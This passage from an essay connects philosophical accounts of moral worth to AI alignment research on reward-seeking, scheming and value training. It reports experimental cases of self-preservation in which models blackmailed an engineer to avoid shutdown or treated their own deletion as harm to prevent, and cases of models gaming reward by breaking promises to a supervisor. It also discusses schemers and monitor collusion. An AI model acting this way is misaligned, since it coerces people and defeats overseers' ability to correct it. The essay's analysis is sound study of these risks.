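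This is good evidence that the models can produce the considerations a philosopher would think relevant. But four much smaller models captured between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent. One of them, LLaMA 3.1 8B, did better than Gemini on this measure (86.2 against 83.6), although its open-ended answers were much worse (53.5 against 71.9). Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge, but a long list of fairly general points may match most of what a philosopher writes. If so, the measure is a poor test of how well a model understands a particular dilemma.

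Even a perfect rubric would not show what the model would do. A man can write an excellent list of reasons to visit his sick friend and then stay at home. He can also visit because he hopes to inherit the friend's house. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models make their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

Some philosophers think that nobody can be fully aware of a moral reason without being motivated by it. If they are right, recognising moral reasons would bring a machine closer to acting on them. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) contrasts this view with the orthogonality thesis, which says that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The rubrics don't show which view is right, because the first view is about agents who really appreciate a reason, and a model might list a reason without appreciating it.

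Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, come closer to testing action. They put nine models in charge of simulated tasks where each had to take a definite step or hold back. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. They worded each scenario in five ways, keeping the morally relevant facts the same, and ran it many times. In the most extreme case, changing only the wording shifted how often a model took the step by 99 percentage points. None of the nine models behaved coherently across all three scenarios.

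Libert and colleagues designed the dilemmas so that both options were defensible, and a person torn between two reasonable choices may also be swayed by something trivial. But a shift of 99 points means the model nearly always chose one option under one wording and the other option under a different wording, so the morally relevant facts can't fully explain the choice. This doesn't prove that the models never respond to such facts, because, as with Markovits's dog-lover, what a model would do in one situation doesn't tell us what moved it in another.

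One could ask a model for its reasons and challenge its answers. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes doing this systematically, on the theory that imitation reasoning should break down when someone questions particular steps of an argument. This may expose a model that can't connect its verdict with its premises. But a skilled debater can defend a verdict she reached for different reasons, so a good defence doesn't show what produced the verdict.

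Looking inside the model could be more direct. According to the same paper, researchers have traced causal links between internal representations in smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. On Howard's account, they would also have to determine what goal those considerations serve.

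## Good behaviour produced by training: what motive lies behind it

Developers make AI systems honest partly by rewarding honest answers. If these systems have motives at all, they may be honest for the sake of the reward, much as Kant's shopkeeper is honest because it is good for business. But rewards can also produce a motive that aims at something other than the reward, and some researchers have recently run experiments to try to distinguish the two.

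### How training reinforces behaviour

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it in two further ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples of good responses and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make similar responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program.

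Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, gives the rule for a basic form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm reinforces each action in proportion to its "return", the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The return on an action is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, each multiplied by a discount γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Suppose an assistant admits a mistake in some code, explains it and then fixes it, and the grader awards a single point at the third step. If γ is 0.9, the return on the admission is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. One assistant might have admitted the mistake because the user needed to know, and another because graders like candour. Both would get 0.81, because the calculation doesn't include motive. Training strengthens whatever in the system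 led to the admission.

Some graders also read the model's written reasoning, so they can reward a model for writing "the user needs to know this". But a model that wants approval can write the same thing.

Training treats two motives alike only while they lead to the same behaviour. If graders prefer flattery to unwelcome truths, an assistant that wants approval will score higher than one that cares about the user, and training will favour the desire for approval.

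### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to predict which motives training will produce. The model treats training as similar to natural selection, but acting on "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI system that influence what it does. When a pattern leads to actions that earn reward, training strengthens it, and it goes on to influence the system in deployment, when people use the system for real work. A pattern is fit to the extent that the actions it causes during training help to give it this influence.

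These events form a causal chain, and motives can aim at different points along it. In Redwood Research's summary, three families of motive do about equally well in training:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that this influence would help them to get, such as long-term power, and behave well in training as a means to it.
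- Kludges are patchworks of narrower motives, such as pleasing the user and getting programs through their tests, which together earn high reward.

Kant's shopkeeper is most like a fitness-seeker. A schemer is more like a shopkeeper who charges fair prices but plans to raise them once his rivals have closed. A kludge is like a shopkeeper who dislikes arguments, enjoys being thanked and always rounds down, and whose prices happen to be fair in his own street.

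Since all three families do well, other factors must determine which one emerges. Redwood Research calls these "implicit priors". A single goal that applies everywhere might get reinforced in more situations than a patchwork would. But a schemer also has to work out that good behaviour serves its plan, and that extra step may disappear if training never requires it. These are conjectures, and the essay says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

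Care for the user is not among the motives with maximal fitness, because a system that cares about users loses reward whenever the grader rewards something that harms them. However, Redwood Research accepts that good motives could come close with techniques such as inoculation prompting. For example, developers might tell a model during training that it may exploit a badly written test. A model that wants to do as they ask can then earn the reward without going against their wishes.

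In the behavioural selection model, "motivation" has a thin sense. Attributing a motive to a system means adopting a model that predicts which outcomes its choices will track, including in new situations. This is much less than Arpaly means by moral concern or Kant by a maxim, so having a good motive in this sense doesn't show that a system deserves credit. But it is enough to distinguish a shopkeeper who wants profit from one who doesn't want to cheat a child, since they will treat the child differently once cheating becomes profitable.

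Mallen later clarified that the point of distinguishing the families is that they act alike in training but may act very differently in deployment, where a schemer would have more to gain from misbehaving. Mallen also acknowledged that the model leaves out the effects of reflection, which might be the main source of AI motives. Herman would think this a large omission, because a theory of which incentives training strengthens leaves out the step where the agent takes one of them as her reason for acting.

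### A worked example

Suppose an assistant is honest either because it cares about the user or because it wants approval, and we think the two motives equally likely. We watch it answer a thousand questions honestly, but in each case the honest answer is also the one people like. These answers are equally likely under either motive, so the probability of each motive is still 50 per cent.

Then a user asks whether her business plan is ready to show to investors. It isn't, but she plainly hopes to hear that it is, and flattery would win her approval. Suppose that an assistant that cares about her would be honest 95 per cent of the time, and one that wants approval only 20 per cent. The assistant tells her the truth. The probability that it cares is now

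(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.475 ÷ 0.575 ≈ 0.83.

The table uses the same invented numbers and also shows what would follow from another honest answer of this kind, or from flattery.

| What the assistant does | Chance of this if it cares | Chance of this if it wants approval | Probability that it cares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a thousand honest answers that people like | Same | Same | 50% |
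| Then gives one honest answer when flattery would win approval | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Then gives a second honest answer of this kind | 95% | 20% | 96% |
| Flatters the user at the first such opportunity instead | 5% | 80% | 6% |

A thousand ordinary honest answers provide no evidence of care over approval-seeking if both motives make honesty equally likely. But if honesty were 99.9 per cent likely under care and 99.8 per cent likely under approval-seeking, a thousand independent honest answers would raise the probability of care from 50 per cent to about 73 per cent. A long record of good conduct can therefore be evidence of a good motive, though a single case in which the two motives would probably lead to different behaviour may be stronger evidence.

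The conclusion also depends on the probability we start with. If we initially gave care only a 10 per cent chance of being the motive, perhaps because graders often reward flattery, the honest answer about the business plan would raise that to about 35 per cent.

A more serious difficulty is that we may have left out a hypothesis. An assistant that wants approval might suspect that the business plan is a test of honesty, and tell the truth because it expects researchers to approve. Suppose this assistant would also be honest 95 per cent of the time, and that the three hypotheses start equally likely. After the honest answer, care and test-aware approval-seeking each have a probability of about 45 per cent, and only simple approval-seeking has become unlikely. Observing behaviour avoids Kant's doubts about introspection only if the observer can devise a situation in which the motives lead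 to different acts.

### Whether the reward is the motive

A small child whose parents praise her for telling the truth may at first tell it to get the praise. Later she may come to care about not deceiving people, and own up to something even when nobody would otherwise find out and nobody is likely to thank her. Praise helped produce her honesty, but it is no longer her reason for being honest. Similarly, natural selection probably favoured parents who loved their children, but parents don't love their children in order to spread their genes.

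A training incentive can shape an AI system's motive without being that motive. Kant's shopkeeper gets no moral credit for charging fair prices because he does it for profit, not because profit once taught him to do it. If training gave a system a concern for users, and it told the truth out of that concern, its history of rewards wouldn't make its motive self-interested like his.

Kant could still object that the system did nothing to earn this concern, just as the philanthropist did nothing to earn his sympathy. But this objection applies equally to a concern that arose without any reward. On the right-reasons view, moral worth depends on the consideration that moves the agent now. The view also doesn't require that the motive could survive without support. A teacher might resign if the school stopped paying her, yet stay late with a struggling pupil entirely for the pupil's sake.

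Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, of OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests AI systems for deception), draw much the same distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model may consistently do what earns reward without representing its grader at all. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what the developers want.

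To separate these motives, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictitious memos, articles and papers, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy's documents described an OpenAI grader that rewards finishing a task at all costs, and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers set the grader against the leaders because, in earlier trials that described only one authority's preference, models inferred that other authorities shared it. A model that did what the grader rewarded might therefore have been trying to please its users.

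The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in a course of reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Each had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
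| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

One copy of the late model broke only 9 per cent of its promises, the fewest of the four, but its twin, which had different beliefs about what the grader rewarded, broke nearly all of them. The first copy's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended largely on those beliefs, which makes it a good candidate for the shopkeeper's position. The early model had also been through reinforcement learning, but its beliefs about the grader made much less difference to its behaviour. So two systems can both behave as they do because of reward in training, yet differ in how far they aim at reward.

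Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with choices that have no moral importance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and leaders. When the documents set users against leaders without involving the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little.

The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and training a model on fictitious documents may change more than its beliefs about the grader. A model can also behave well in order to win the grader's approval. When the researchers stated the grader's preference in a prompt instead of instilling it through training, one model chose what users wanted, reasoning that graders would reward this.

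### Training a model to explain itself

If training on good acts doesn't determine the motive, developers might do better to train on the reasons too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas where some did seriously wrong things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three such dilemmas, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

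Researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas much like the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Although every example showed good behaviour, the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent.

The researchers then generated responses with extra instructions, for example to be transparent and to think carefully about the role of AI in the world. They removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the responses. In these responses, the assistant again resisted the temptation but more often discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

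The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of ethical deliberation, because the extra instructions could have improved the responses in other ways. But further results also suggest that deliberation helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations worked about as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times the size, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, the document that sets out Anthropic's values for it, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

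By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas resembling the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour seems to have depended on how closely a situation resembled the test, much as a shopkeeper might be honest only with customers he knows are inspectors.

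Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation a model gives to the user, not its internal reasoning, so their findings don't establish that the better models do the right thing for the right reasons. The explanations in the training data are text for the model to imitate, just as the good acts are. Training makes the model more likely to say that blackmail would violate someone's privacy, whether or not privacy had anything to do with its choice.

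The model's improved behaviour suggests that training on reasons affected whatever produces its choices. Its explanations are weaker evidence, because it could have learned to recite reasons without changing what it did. What changed could be its concern for the people involved, or a general caution about anything that looks like an ethical dilemma. Another reason to be careful is that, after training on documents about Claude's constitution, the researchers' models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This suggests that they hadn't fully identified with the character in the documents.

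### Teaching the values before the behaviour

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, state more explicitly that they want a model to learn to do "the right thing for the right reasons." Their method adds a stage of training after the model has learned to predict text and before it sees examples of good behaviour. In this stage, the model trains on many invented documents that discuss a model spec, which is a developer's written description of how a model should behave. The documents also explain the values behind the spec.

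In their simplest experiment, researchers taught two copies of a small model the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first read documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other had read documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

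The two copies resemble Arpaly's two Oxfam donors, who give the same amount for different reasons. Copies that read the documents without the cheese training showed the wider values less strongly, so learning the preferences seems to have reinforced the value that explained them. This counts against the objection that each copy had acquired two separate tendencies, one about cheese and one about prices or America. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a press report on the study, adds that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

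Li and colleagues then tried the method on dilemmas in which a model working as a company's email agent learns it may be replaced. The figures show how often two open models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Examples of good behaviour with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then examples of good behaviour | 5% | 7% |

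With enough examples, training on written reasoning eventually did about as well on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may mainly have made learning more efficient.

The researchers also compared three versions of the spec. One contained only rules, another explained the values behind the rules, and a third expanded each rule into many smaller ones. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes twisted them to justify harm. For example, one described its own deletion as the sort of irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. Qwen2.5-32B twisted the rules in this way 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with the smaller rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. Explaining the values worked best here, but more detailed rules also helped, even though they gave the model no better reasons to follow them.

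Neither this study nor *Teaching Claude Why* shows what motive a model acted on. Both are also connected to the developer, Anthropic. Li did this study in an Anthropic fellowship programme, with Anthropic staff as advisers. The Decoder reports that Li's team published its code and data but had not tested the method against reinforcement learning or on other kinds of misbehaviour.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the general approach independently, using a case close to Kant's shopkeeper. Models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. They can follow a charter, which shares out work among qualified crews without regard to cost, or hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on documents describing one motive or the other, and then on 8,192 examples in which both motives favoured the same crew. When the motives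 later conflicted, models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and those trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

So far this supports Li and colleagues. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter models followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though in conversation they still endorsed it about as often as before.

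The researchers also varied the extra cost of following the charter. With the original examples, the charter models kept following it as the cost rose. When 2 per cent of the examples favoured profit, they gave it up increasingly often. Arpaly's test measures a person's concern by what it takes to stop them acting on it. By that test, a few examples had made the models' concern for the charter shallow, and asking the models what they valued would not have revealed this.

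Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In one experiment, models that reasoned in writing before choosing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew. Still, the setting was simple, the researchers ran most conditions only once, and they think AI companies may have better methods than the published ones.

Other developers have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one model on stories about AI systems that behave well and another on stories about AI systems that behave badly. After reinforcement learning had taught both models to reason, they differed little on realistic tests. The stories didn't teach a particular set of values, so the result is only indirect evidence about Li's method.

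Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports mostly good results with Gemini 3 Flash, but early versions could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them. In one failed attempt, the researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Their examples all seemed reasonable, but the model learned the behaviour without the reason for it and asked for clarification even when someone wanted to know what 1 + 1 was.

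### Safety and moral worth

An AI system is safe if it behaves acceptably in the situations it will meet, including those where nobody is checking, but the moral worth of an act depends on why the system did it. The shopkeeper in Arpaly's imaginary economy never wrongs anyone, yet earns no moral credit. The same would be true of a reward-seeking system whose grader was always present and never mistaken.

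An unreliable agent can also deserve credit for a right act, as Markovits's dog-lover does for his rescue. If an AI system can act for moral reasons at all, it might deserve credit for telling one user the truth for her sake, even if a slight change in her wording would have led it to lie and developers therefore shouldn't rely on it.

A motive that gives an action no moral worth can still be useful. Developers sometimes have one copy of a model watch another for misbehaviour, and worry that the two might collude. Redwood Research argues that a reward-seeking monitor would probably report the other copy, because it cares only about its own reward and would be rewarded for reporting. This would stop working once the misbehaviour became too subtle for the developers to recognise, since the monitor would no longer expect a reward for reporting it.

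Concern for a worthwhile end doesn't guarantee good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues describe a blackmail test in which the model had the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that it couldn't serve them once the company had shut it down, so it should threaten to expose an employee's affair. Herman would say that the model lacked a commitment to morality as a limit on how it pursued other ends. After training on advice about dilemmas, the model wrote that its goal didn't justify every means of achieving it.

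Safety researchers have a practical reason to care about motives, which help predict what a system will do when the incentives change. But they can accept any training that produces reliable conduct. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the areas covered in training, and that the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. If this holds up, it is good news for safety, whether the models came to care about people or only about reward. Judging whether a model deserves credit requires evidence of its motives. A fall in misbehaviour from 22 to 3 per cent is a reason to expect fewer bad acts in similar situations, but it does not show why the model behaved well in the other 97 per cent.
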